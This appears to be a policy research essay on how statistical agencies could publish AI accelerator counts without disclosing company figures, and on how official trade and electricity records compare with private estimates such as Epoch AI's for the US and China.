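The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods statistical offices use. Its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* assumes that anyone trying to uncover a company's figure is probably a competitor, who already knows one of the numbers in the total.

Suppose a US agency wants to publish how many accelerators suppliers shipped to country A in a year. Three suppliers shipped 700,000, 200,000 and 100,000, for a total of 1 million. The second supplier can subtract its own 200,000 from the total and learn that the largest shipped at most 800,000, which is only 14% above the true figure.

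Whether the agency can publish the total depends on the test:

| Test | The total is unsafe if | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | Fewer than three companies contribute | Safe |
| Dominance, one company | The largest contributes more than 90% | Safe, at 70% |
| Dominance, two companies | The two largest contribute more than 87% | Unsafe, at 90% |
| p-percent, with p at 15 | The rest is less than 15% of the largest | Unsafe, since 100 is below 105 |

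Three is the usual minimum count, while the percentages vary between agencies. The p-percent rule in full is that a total $X$ is unsafe if

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100} \times x_1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two largest contributions. Here the left side is 1,000 − 700 − 200 = 100 and the right side is 0.15 × 700 = 105, so the agency has to suppress the total. With p at 14, the threshold would be 98 and the agency could publish. Agencies keep p secret, since anyone who knew it could use it to narrow down the hidden figures.

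The p-percent rule is the best of these tests for AI compute. The minimum count doesn't account for company size, and one-company dominance doesn't protect two large rivals from each other. If two cloud companies had 500 and 490 units in a state and all the others had 10 combined, neither would have more than 90% of the total, but the second could estimate the first's figure to within 2%. Two-company dominance would block that total, but it can suppress too much. It would also block a total made up of 420, 400 and 80, although the second company's best estimate of the first's figure would be 19% too high.

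Before running any test, the agency should treat subsidiaries of the same parent as one company. Otherwise, three data centres owned by three differently named companies would pass the minimum count even if all three companies belonged to Meta.

Whether a total is safe to publish also depends on whose figures the agency is protecting. Suppose five companies own the 1,000 accelerators in country A, holding 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100. Subtracting the two largest holdings leaves 450, far above the threshold of 45, so the total is safe for the owners. But the second supplier can still subtract its own 200 from the same total. An agency that surveyed only owners might not check for this, so it should test every total against both owners and suppliers.

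### Hiding a second figure

Suppressing one figure doesn't help if readers can recover it by subtraction. Suppose the agency also publishes shipments to two other countries and a total for all three:

| Country | True figure | Only A hidden | A and C hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Hidden | Hidden |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 1,600 | 1,600 | Hidden |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

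If the agency hides only country A's figure, anyone can work it out by subtracting the other countries' figures from the total (5,000 − 2,400 − 1,600 = 1,000). The agency therefore has to hide a second country's figure as well, even though that figure would be safe to publish on its own. This is called secondary suppression. If the agency hides C's figure, readers can work out only that A and C add up to 2,600.

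The agency should also test the 2,600, because the same suppliers sell in both countries. If they shipped 700, 600 and 300 to C, their totals across the two countries are 1,400, 800 and 400. The remaining 400 is above the threshold of 210, so the combined figure is safe. If C had the same market shares as A, the combined figure would fail and the agency would have to hide B too. Hiding two figures also fails when each comes from a single company, because each company can subtract its own figure from the combined figure to get the other's.

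The agency would have to hide more figures in a more detailed table. If it publishes quarterly figures by country, along with totals for each quarter and each country, hiding one figure usually means hiding at least three others. Software chooses which ones, and its choice affects how much information is lost. *Magnitude tabular data* reports a test on synthetic data in which two programs protected the same table of 148,140 figures. One hid an extra 16% of the figures, which made up 23% of the table's value. The other hid an extra 11%, which made up only 4% of the value. A table of AI compute would probably lose more than this because AI compute is so concentrated.

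Trade statistics follow a looser rule because the standard tests would hide a very large proportion of detailed trade tables. Statistical offices in the EU hide a trader's figures only if the trader asks. Taiwan does the same, according to *About Statistical Confidentiality*. When Taiwanese customs grants a request, it combines the affected countries under a "confidential country" code and may withhold the quantity. The product's total worldwide value normally stays the same. If a large server maker got this protection, an analyst could still see the total value of Taiwan's server exports, but perhaps not how much went to the United States.

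### Alternatives to suppression

An agency has several other options, each with a cost for someone who wants timely trends:

| Method | What users would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider regions | Southeast Asia instead of Malaysia | No national trend |
| Longer delay | The total from a year ago | Out of date when growth is fast |
| Ranges | "1 to 2 million" | Small changes disappear |
| Index numbers | 100 in the first quarter, 135 in the latest | No way to compare the size of countries |
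| Added noise | A slightly altered total | Small changes may not be real |
| Companies' consent | The exact total | Gaps if a company refuses |
| Access for approved researchers | Studies based on the full data | Months of waiting, and results still need checking |

Of these, only consent allows a regular public series for each owner, because each series would reveal one company's figures. The closest substitute is a total for a group, such as all cloud companies.

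Publishing totals for wider regions protects company figures less than it would in most industries. Merging two countries makes a total safer only if it brings in other companies or evens out their shares. If the same three suppliers have the same shares in both countries, and each country's total fails the p-percent rule, the merged total fails it too.

Delaying publication doesn't change the result of the test either. The agency would have to decide that old figures are less sensitive, which seems reasonable for AI chips. But if the stock triples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock did in 2025, a year-old total shows only a third of the current amount.

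Ranges seem better for national trends. Suppose each range is twice as wide as the one before (1 to 2 million, 2 to 4 million and so on). A stock that triples every year would move up a range about every eight months, so users would still see the growth. The ranges would be about as wide as those in many private estimates, but users could be more confident that the true figure was inside them. The U.S. Census Bureau sometimes publishes ranges in place of suppressed figures. It also publishes the number of establishments in every table because it doesn't consider those counts a disclosure. An agency could publish the number of data centres in each state while hiding their capacity.

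An index hides how much a dominant company ships but not how fast its shipments grow. If the largest supplier's shipments rise from 700 to 1,050 while the others' stay at 300, the index rises from 100 to 135, and rivals who know their own sales were flat can guess that the largest supplier grew. One reliable outside figure for total shipments in any quarter would also let a reader convert the entire index back into numbers of accelerators.

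The agency can add noise by slightly changing each company's figure before calculating the total. Most of the changes cancel out when the total covers hundreds of companies, but in country A, a 10% change to the largest supplier's figure would move the total by 7%. Keeping each company's adjustment the same every quarter would largely preserve the total's growth rate, but the total itself would still be wrong.

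Consent could make the biggest difference because the agency may need only one company to agree. If the largest supplier in country A accepts the risk, the agency only has to protect the other two. The largest supplier could subtract its own 700 from the total and learn that the second shipped at most 300, but that is 50% above the true figure, so the total passes easily with p at 15. However, the largest supplier could then stop the series by withdrawing its consent.

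### How official statistics handled uranium and aircraft

US uranium mining is a useful precedent because so few companies do it. EIA has tried several approaches to avoid disclosing company data, including rounding some production figures for 2002 to 2004 to the nearest 100,000 or 200,000 pounds. Production later fell so low that the same rounding would have removed most of the information. The 2019 total was 174,000 pounds, according to EIA's *U.S. uranium production fell to an all-time annual low in 2019* (2020).

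In 2020 EIA withheld total US uranium production for the second quarter to avoid "violating protections that the EIA has committed to provide", according to The Deep Dive's *US Uranium Production Hits All Time Low*. Five facilities were producing, so the problem was presumably that one company dominated output or owned several of them. EIA also withheld the total for the whole year, but World Nuclear News' *US uranium production up again* gives an industry association's estimate of 6 tonnes of uranium (about 16,000 pounds of concentrate). Withholding the official figure therefore didn't keep the approximate total secret.

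EIA then announced a change to its survey instructions, which would describe production figures as public information that EIA may release in a form that identifies the company (Federal Register, 2021). EIA published a total of 21,000 pounds for 2021, and its *Domestic Uranium Production Report First-Quarter 2026* (2026) lists the quarterly output of every facility by name. The White Mesa mill in Utah produced 788,404 of the 1,039,075 pounds, or 76%. Under the p-percent rule, that total would be safe to publish with p at 15 but not at 20, though EIA can now publish it either way. The report's chart still marks one value, presumably for 2020, as withheld, so the change doesn't seem to have led EIA to release the older data.

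EIA could do something similar with its proposed data-centre survey, for example by publishing each site's location and installed IT power while keeping its chip models confidential. It would have to decide this before collecting the data. Cloud companies would probably object more than uranium producers, and some might answer less carefully or not at all if the survey turned out to be voluntary.

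An agency can instead merge categories, as the U.S. Census Bureau did with aircraft exports. Starting with the January 2009 data, the bureau stopped publishing detailed export figures for parts of the aircraft industry, according to its *Aircraft Industry Trade Data Changes* (2009). It replaced them with a single code for civilian aircraft, engines and parts, which combined 66 export codes, according to *Domestic Industry*. The bureau's notice doesn't give a reason, but Boeing's dominance of American airliner exports is a likely one.

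The bureau made the same change in its other classification systems because users could otherwise have recovered the detail from them. The broad category is still published, and FRED's *Exports of goods* (2026) has annual values through 2025. Users can follow the industry's exports but can't separate airliners from engines. Figures for a new code covering servers that contain accelerators could also be combined into a broader category if only a few companies traded under it.

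### How outsiders fill the gaps

Someone can often work out a suppressed figure by combining facts that reveal little on their own, which is known as the mosaic problem. Company accounts give revenue, press releases give the number of chips at particular sites, and satellite images show how much cooling a building has, as they did for Google's Omaha site.

A total can pass the p-percent rule by a wide margin and still reveal one company's figure. Suppose four companies have 150,000, 140,000, 120,000 and 90,000 accelerators in a state, and the agency publishes the total of 500,000. The remainder after the two largest is 210,000, far above the threshold of 22,500. But if every company except the second has announced its own figure, anyone can subtract those three figures, which sum to 360,000, from the total and get the second company's 140,000 exactly.

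A stricter version of the test allows for outside estimates. If a competitor can estimate the smaller companies' figures to within $q$ percent, the total is unsafe when

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{q} \times x_1$$

With p at 15 and no outside knowledge ($q$ = 100), the remainder has to be at least 15% of the largest figure. If satellite images let competitors estimate the smaller sites to within 20%, the minimum rises to 75%. The five owners in country A would pass, since their remainder of 450 is more than 75% of 300. If the estimates improved to within 5%, the minimum would be three times the largest figure, and the five owners would fail despite their fairly even split. Better private tracking could force an agency to publish less.

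Foreign governments' statistics can also reveal a withheld figure. If Taiwan withheld its server exports to the United States, an analyst could look at American imports from Taiwan instead. Lists of traders can also reveal one company's figures. If HMRC's monthly list has only one importer under a product code, the published value for that code is the value of that company's imports. Statistical offices can't check every outside source, so some risk of disclosure will remain whichever test they use.

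### Figures that are already public

Some would argue that agencies shouldn't withhold numbers that anyone can look up. Withholding Meta's published count of its GB200s would inconvenience analysts without protecting Meta. The uranium case supports this view, because an approximate figure for the withheld 2020 total was available from another source.

The argument is weaker when the public figure is an estimate. A rival who thinks a company has between 200,000 and 400,000 accelerators would learn a lot from an official figure of 310,000. A company might also announce the size of one site while keeping its total fleet secret. An agency should therefore relax protection only for the exact figure a company has published, and ask for consent before releasing anything more detailed.

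A company's published figure can also make other companies' figures easier to work out. In country A, the agency could safely publish the total once the largest supplier consented, as long as that supplier's own figure stayed secret. If the largest supplier also announced that it had shipped 700, the second supplier could subtract 700 and its own 200 from the total and learn that the third had shipped exactly 100. The agency could then stop protecting the largest supplier's figure, but it would have to suppress the total again to protect the two smaller suppliers.

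## Combining the records and testing them against private estimates

Analysts can test an official total for AI compute against the private estimates that most people use now. But private researchers already draw on customs records and building permits, so an analyst has to check which sources the two figures share before treating agreement between them as confirmation.

### How private trackers make their estimates

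Epoch AI bases its chip sales data mostly on company accounts. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an assumed price. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia receives between $33,000 and $42,000 per GB200, so $50 billion in GB200 revenue would mean 1.2 to 1.5 million chips.

Nvidia has disclosed two totals that can be used to check this method. For sales outside China through October 2025, the model gives 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s), and Nvidia's figure is 4 million. For Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. Epoch AI suggests that the prices it used may be slightly too high or that it assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, but it hasn't resolved the difference. Nvidia's chips are also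 the easiest to estimate. The TPU estimates rely on statements by Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and on a model of what each chip costs to make. The Huawei estimates combine figures from outside analysts. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its numbers for Amazon.

These data are quite current. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the compute of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Quarterly compute sales across all chip designers have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, cumulative sales would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, up from about 20 million at the end of 2025.

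Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the chips among companies. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how much each one buys. The research firm Omdia, for example, put Microsoft's 2024 purchases at 485,000 Nvidia chips and Meta's at 224,000. Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its capital budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. On these estimates, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

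Epoch AI finds individual sites through news and satellite images, then estimates their power and compute with the help of permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* page put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026. The figure was 26% at the end of March, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. TechSpot reports that estimates of a site's capacity based on its cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

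In October 2026 Epoch AI added a database that uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips end up. Epoch AI puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the method takes advantage of companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The same article puts China's share of the world's accelerators at 18% by number. China's two shares imply that its average accelerator has about half the performance of the average one elsewhere.

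Academic and commercial datasets contain some of the same information. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI Supercomputers* that their dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. They hide the names of Chinese systems and round the systems' specifications. SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't check its numbers. It also uses satellite images, but estimates based on such images can differ. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

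| Private dataset | Main inputs | Government records among them | Coverage or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip sales | Revenue, prices, analysts' estimates | None directly, but securities law requires most of the accounts | Most 90% intervals span a factor of about two |
| Epoch AI, owners | Chip sales, customer shares, capital spending | As above | Leaves out smuggled chips and location |
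| Epoch AI, data centres | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Permits | 44% of world compute |
| Epoch AI, imports | Trade data, domestic production | Customs records | National shares |
| Pilz and colleagues | Reports on individual systems | Few | 10–20% of world performance in March 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis, data centres | Satellite images and other sources | Not public | Not public |

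Government publications also borrow from private estimates. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) includes charts of AI computing capacity by country that use Epoch AI's data. Anyone who cited the note as official confirmation of Epoch AI's figures would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Two estimates for the United States

Suppose an analyst wants the US stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The trade estimate is:

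$$S = \frac{V \times a}{v \times (1 - 1/G)}$$

$V$ is the year's imports, $a$ is the AI share, $v$ is the import value per H100-equivalent, and $G$ is the factor by which the stock grew during the year. The bracket is needed because 2025 imports are only part of the stock. For example, if the stock tripled during 2025, two thirds of the year-end stock arrived that year.

Imports under the tariff heading for computers were $251.0 billion. The AI share could be from 30% to 60%, as in the customs example, so the central case uses 45%. Epoch AI collected prices of $2.6 million to $4 million for racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, or about $14,000 to $22,000 per H100-equivalent. Complete H100 servers cost the largest buyers about $24,000 per GPU. At a central value of $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the imports contain 6.3 million H100-equivalents. Dividing by two thirds gives a stock of 9.4 million.

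The power estimate uses the energy formula from the conversion section with one extra factor:

$$S = \frac{E \times a}{8{,}760 \times \text{PUE} \times u \times w} \times \frac{\ln G}{1 - 1/G}$$

A year's electricity use reflects the average number of chips running during the year, but a fast-growing stock of chips ends the year well above its average. The last factor corrects for this, assuming a constant growth rate, and equals 1.65 if the stock triples over the year.

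The electricity figure has to come from Berkeley Lab's model, even though that model uses shipment data. Steady growth from its 192 TWh for 2024 to Smith and colleagues' reference case for 2030 gives about 235 TWh in 2025. AI's share of that is the weakest input. The researchers expect AI servers' share to reach 55% by 2030, so 30% seems a reasonable guess for 2025, within a range of 20% to 45%. Each H100-equivalent needs about 1.1 kW, midway between the figures for an H100 and a GB300. With the earlier central values for PUE and load factor, these inputs imply that an average of 9.1 million H100-equivalents were running during 2025, and 15.0 million at year-end.

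| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 5.6 million | 9.4 million | 14.0 million |
| Power | 8.7 million | 15.0 million | 28.6 million |

The ranges combine the errors in each estimate's inputs, assuming that these errors are independent and that growth is between 2.5-fold and fourfold. The true uncertainty is larger, because the ranges don't include any error in the 235 TWh figure and the ranges for the AI shares are judgements.

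The two ranges overlap between 8.7 and 14.0 million, but the central power estimate is 60% higher than the central trade estimate. This is surprising because the trade estimate includes uninstalled chips, so it should be higher than the power estimate.

### What the gap could mean

| Possible cause | Effect | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are waiting for power or installation | Trade above power | A survey of installed equipment |
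| Accelerators entered as boards, under 8473.30 | Trade too low | Published imports under that code |
| The assumed value per H100-equivalent is too high | Trade too low | Prices in entries or licence files |
| Servers crossed the border twice or left again | Trade too high | Export filings |
| Smugglers took chips out of the country | Trade too high | End-use checks, other countries' import data |
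| The AI share of electricity is too high | Power too high | Separate meter readings or survey answers for AI servers |

If the trade estimate for the United States in 2025 is too low, the missing boards are the most likely cause. Raising it to 15 million H100-equivalents at the same value per unit would require AI hardware to make up 72% of imports under the computer heading. That would leave $71 billion for all laptops, ordinary servers and disk drives, about half the heading's total import value in 2024. Some of the accelerators must have come in under another code, or the power estimate is too high, and both could easily be true.

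Smuggling out of the United States would push the trade estimate up, so it can't explain this gap. Smuggling matters more in Asia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $34,000 per accelerator, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 94,000 accelerators.

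Smuggled goods may show up in Chinese customs data because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so the importer has less reason to hide them than the exporter in Malaysia does. The gap could also have an innocent explanation. For example, China might record Malaysia as the origin of a server that arrived through Singapore, while Malaysia listed Singapore as the destination. The gap therefore doesn't measure smuggling, though it is a good reason to look at individual declarations.

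Chips waiting to move can also create a large gap. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Hong Kong has its own customs records, so those chips could appear there without appearing in the mainland's, and they would use no electricity in either place. If the report is right, counting them as installed would inflate China's stock by about a third of its end-2025 level. The number is somewhat doubtful because, at $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported from H200 and related sales in China in one quarter. Distributors may have accumulated them over a longer period, or Nvidia may not yet have counted all of them as sales.

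### Why agreement can mislead

It is tempting to average the trade and power estimates. That works well when their errors are independent, because an overestimate in one will often offset an underestimate in the other. Let $\sigma$ be the typical error of each estimate on a logarithmic scale, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. The typical error of the average is then:

$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

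If two estimates are each typically off by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by a factor of 1.33. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by a factor of 1.47, barely better than a single estimate. Adding a third or fourth estimate built on the same input would barely improve the average.

Estimates in this field often share inputs. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts it to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kW each, which matches the assumption in the power estimate above but isn't independent evidence for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts megawatts to chips using the mix of models Nvidia sold. In its example, Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s at 1,500 watts and A100s at 1,000 watts, so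 the method assigns 60% of a customer's new power to H100s. A customer that adds 100 MW is therefore estimated to have added 40,000 of each. If the customer actually bought only H100s, it would have about 67,000 of them, and their total performance would be much higher than the estimate.

Waugh's trade figures also can't independently confirm the central trade estimate, because both come from the same customs entries. He calculates that the US goods deficit in 2025 would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the AI boom. Computer hardware is about half of his AI category, which suggests roughly $100 billion of extra hardware, close to the $113 billion of AI imports in the central estimate. But an accelerator that importers declared under the wrong code could be missing from both figures.

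A shared input can also push two estimates apart. The trade and power estimates both rely on the assumption that the US stock tripled in 2025, a growth rate taken from Epoch AI's figure for the world. If the US stock grew only 2.5-fold, the trade estimate rises to 10.5 million and the power estimate falls to 13.9 million, which narrows the gap by more than a third. If it quadrupled, the estimates move to 8.4 and 16.9 million. Running the customs calculation for earlier years would remove the assumption from the trade estimate, and monthly electricity data would remove it from the power estimate.

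The practical remedy is to list every input behind each estimate and simulate the estimates together. Each run then uses the same randomly chosen growth value in both formulas. Epoch AI similarly warns that its estimated ranges for two compute owners may overlap only because both depend on Nvidia's total sales, and the same company may be ahead whatever that total is.

Component supply provides a more independent check on chip estimates. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and only a few companies make it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares the memory, packaging and advanced silicon that the estimated chips would require with the available supply. If the chips needed more memory than manufacturers produced, the estimates would be too high. Errors in Nvidia's prices wouldn't affect the supply figures.

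### How the US estimates compare with Epoch AI's

Epoch AI's 72% share for the United States appears to run through the middle of 2026, and 何 reports that the share rose to 78% in the first half of that year. The share through the end of 2025 must therefore have been slightly lower than 72%, perhaps 70%. Applying 70% to a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents gives a private estimate of 14 million delivered to the United States by then. With a one-quarter installation delay, about 11 million of them were running.

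The trade estimate should match the delivered figure, and the power estimate should match the running figure. The trade estimate is a third too low and the power estimate about a third too high. Neither difference is large enough to rule out the private estimate, although 14 million is at the very top of the trade range.

Existing evidence could settle much of the trade difference. The value of US imports under 8473.30 is public, and an analyst could add the boards after estimating and removing the share that is gaming cards or other parts. Taiwan's figures also suggest that the computer heading misses many accelerators. Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*, reports that Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, of which 33.5%, or about $192 billion, was data-processing machines. Even if all of these were AI servers, they would amount to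 10.7 million H100-equivalents at $18,000 each, while Epoch AI's growth rate implies worldwide sales of about 19 million over the same months. Part of the shortfall is probably because newer chips cost less per unit of performance, but many accelerators presumably also left Taiwan as boards or bare chips.

The power difference will take longer to resolve. Assuming an AI share of electricity of 22% instead of 30% would lower the power estimate to 11 million, and public records don't rule out either share. EIA's proposed survey could settle this if it collects data on AI servers separately.

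Even a perfect match with the trade estimate wouldn't fully confirm Epoch AI's number. The world total comes from company revenue, which is mostly independent of US import values. But the US share comes from customs data, so the trade estimate is a much better check on the total than on the share.

### China's official total

Unlike the United States, China has published an official figure for its national computing capacity. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 788 exaflops of "intelligent" computing, its term for AI hardware, in mid-2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The figure is for 16-bit operations, which makes it equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

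The private figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 with smuggled chips, or 1.2 million without them. If China's stock doubled during 2025, the mid-year figures would have been about 1.3 million and 850,000, and the official total would be close to the private estimate for legal and domestic chips. But this match depends on the assumed growth rate. If the stock tripled, the mid-year figures would have been 1.1 million and 700,000, and the official total would fall between them. Operators might also report smuggled chips, since owning them isn't an offence in China, and some data centres may not report at all.

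The definition matters more than the exact number. China's broader headline total, which also includes ordinary servers and supercomputers, was 280 exaflops at the end of 2024, of which 90 were intelligent computing. An analyst who put the 90 and the 788 in one series would conclude that China's AI capacity had grown almost ninefold in six months. Most of the jump comes from measuring 32-bit operations for the 90 and 16-bit operations for the 788, because an AI chip can do many more 16-bit operations per second. The totals also don't show how many chips of each model there are, so an outsider can't convert them reliably to the 8-bit speeds that Epoch AI uses.

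Private estimates for China disagree as well, partly because they measure different things:

- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.1 kW each, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's median for smuggling through 2025. The article came out eleven months after that date, so growth could explain much of the difference.
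- Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remotely accessed chips are in other countries, so they belong in an estimate of what Chinese companies can use and not in one of what China hosts.
- The Federal Reserve treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.
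- C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips through six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the total.

China's official figure could help narrow this range, but only if the government published how it collects the data and what share of data centres respond. Without those details, the figure is useful mainly for tracking trends, and only while the definition stays the same.

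### What the records could replace

The table gives a separate judgment for each kind of estimate. "Replace" means an official figure could be good enough for most users to stop relying on the private one. "Check" means records could show whether a private estimate is roughly right.

| Estimate | What records could do | Best official source | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total | Check now, replace later | Imports; a survey that counts accelerators | 2028, if EIA asks for them |
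| Total by owner | Check inside government, but not match in public | Survey answers | 2028, with the results mostly secret |
| Compute by site | Check | Permits, utility filings | Now, for some sites |
| Total by chip type | Check; replace for a few models | Tariff declarations, licences | Now inside government; one to two years for new tariff numbers |
| Planned capacity | Replace state by state | Grid connection requests | 2027 for Texas, several years nationally |
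| Compute used for training | Not match | None | No date without a new reporting rule |
| China's stock | Check | Export filings, mirror statistics | Now |
| World total | Check, but not match | Taiwanese exports | One to two years, with an agreement |

The US total is the strongest candidate for an official figure because Congress could require every large owner to respond. The dates are optimistic. If EIA's first survey doesn't ask about chips, it will improve the power estimate but won't replace any existing estimate.

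Confidentiality rules limit what the government can publish about owners and Nvidia's leading models. Epoch AI can publish an estimate for Microsoft because it never promised Microsoft confidentiality.

Site estimates already combine public records with private work, and probably will continue to. Permits can correct a satellite estimate, but they are scattered among many local offices. Private coverage is also improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute at the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while new sales worldwide have doubled every nine months. If other large sites grow as quickly, trackers may be able to cover more of the total by following a few dozen campuses.

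Official records could replace private estimates soonest for planned capacity, because grid operators also see projects that developers haven't announced. The Texas audit could provide the first good data on how many of these projects are real. Official records are furthest from replacing private estimates of training compute, since no US agency routinely collects the billing records that could support an estimate.

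A world total would normally require dozens of governments to cooperate. Taiwan is an exception because so many chips pass through it. If its customs office added the chip model and quantity to each export declaration, Taiwan could come closer to a world count than the United States could. The count would still miss chips made in China, and Taiwan would have to separate exports of finished servers from exports of boards that return for assembly.

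### Compulsory records or open private work?

The main argument for official statistics is coverage. Private researchers depend on what companies choose to disclose. Jensen Huang's statement about Hopper and Blackwell sales is the best test of Epoch AI's Nvidia model, but it was voluntary. He could stop giving such figures at any time, and Broadcom could do the same for TPUs. A compulsory survey wouldn't rely on voluntary disclosure. It would also cover the many smaller owners whom Epoch AI groups as "Other", and it could collect data on installation, which can't be inferred from company revenue.

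However, compulsory reporting can still be incomplete, as the EU's low reporting rate for data centres showed. An agency can also collect the wrong data for years. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because memory and communication between chips matter so much for that work. Its researchers introduced a new performance index in November 2026 to measure this. EIA would need formal approval to make an equivalent change to a survey.

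Publishing quickly matters more for AI compute than for most statistics. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had updated its sales data and published TPU estimates for the third quarter. An annual survey that takes a year to publish would be badly out of date. But private figures are often provisional. When Epoch AI launched the sales database in January 2026, it estimated the world's capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and its later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Part of the increase may come from an additional quarter of sales rather than a correction.

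Some private estimates also have the advantage of being open. Epoch AI lets anyone reuse its data and publishes much of its code, so a critic who thinks the GB200 price is too high can change it and see how the estimate changes. Nobody outside a statistical agency could do that with confidential survey answers. SemiAnalysis, which is also private, keeps its model closed.

Little public information exists on what private tracking costs, but the teams seem small. Epoch AI credits two people with the announcement of its imports database, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists contributors from three organisations. Both projects also relied on other staff and earlier datasets, so two people couldn't reproduce the work from scratch.

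An official programme would need more people, because it would have to handle confidential files, chase missing answers and check that no table reveals confidential information. A unit of 20 might be enough to link the existing trade and licence records and run a modest survey. It would need statisticians, customs specialists, data engineers, at least one lawyer, and a few people who can tell a GB300 tray from an ordinary server. At $200,000 a person, including overheads, the unit would cost $4 million a year. This is a rough guess and excludes new computer systems, which could cost more than the staff in the first years.

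Companies would bear some of the cost too. EIA estimates that its survey would take 12,200 hours, or about $1.2 million at $100 an hour, and questions about chip models would add to that. These sums are small compared with the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle campus alone at about $35 billion.

Finding the staff could be harder than finding the money. Twenty people would equal almost a tenth of the positions in the part of BIS that handles licensing, so the unit would fit better in the Census Bureau, which already has the trade data. The unit could publish its methods and buy or commission private data, then use its confidential records to report how far off each private estimate was. Agencies could check private estimates of the US total this way years before they were ready to replace them.
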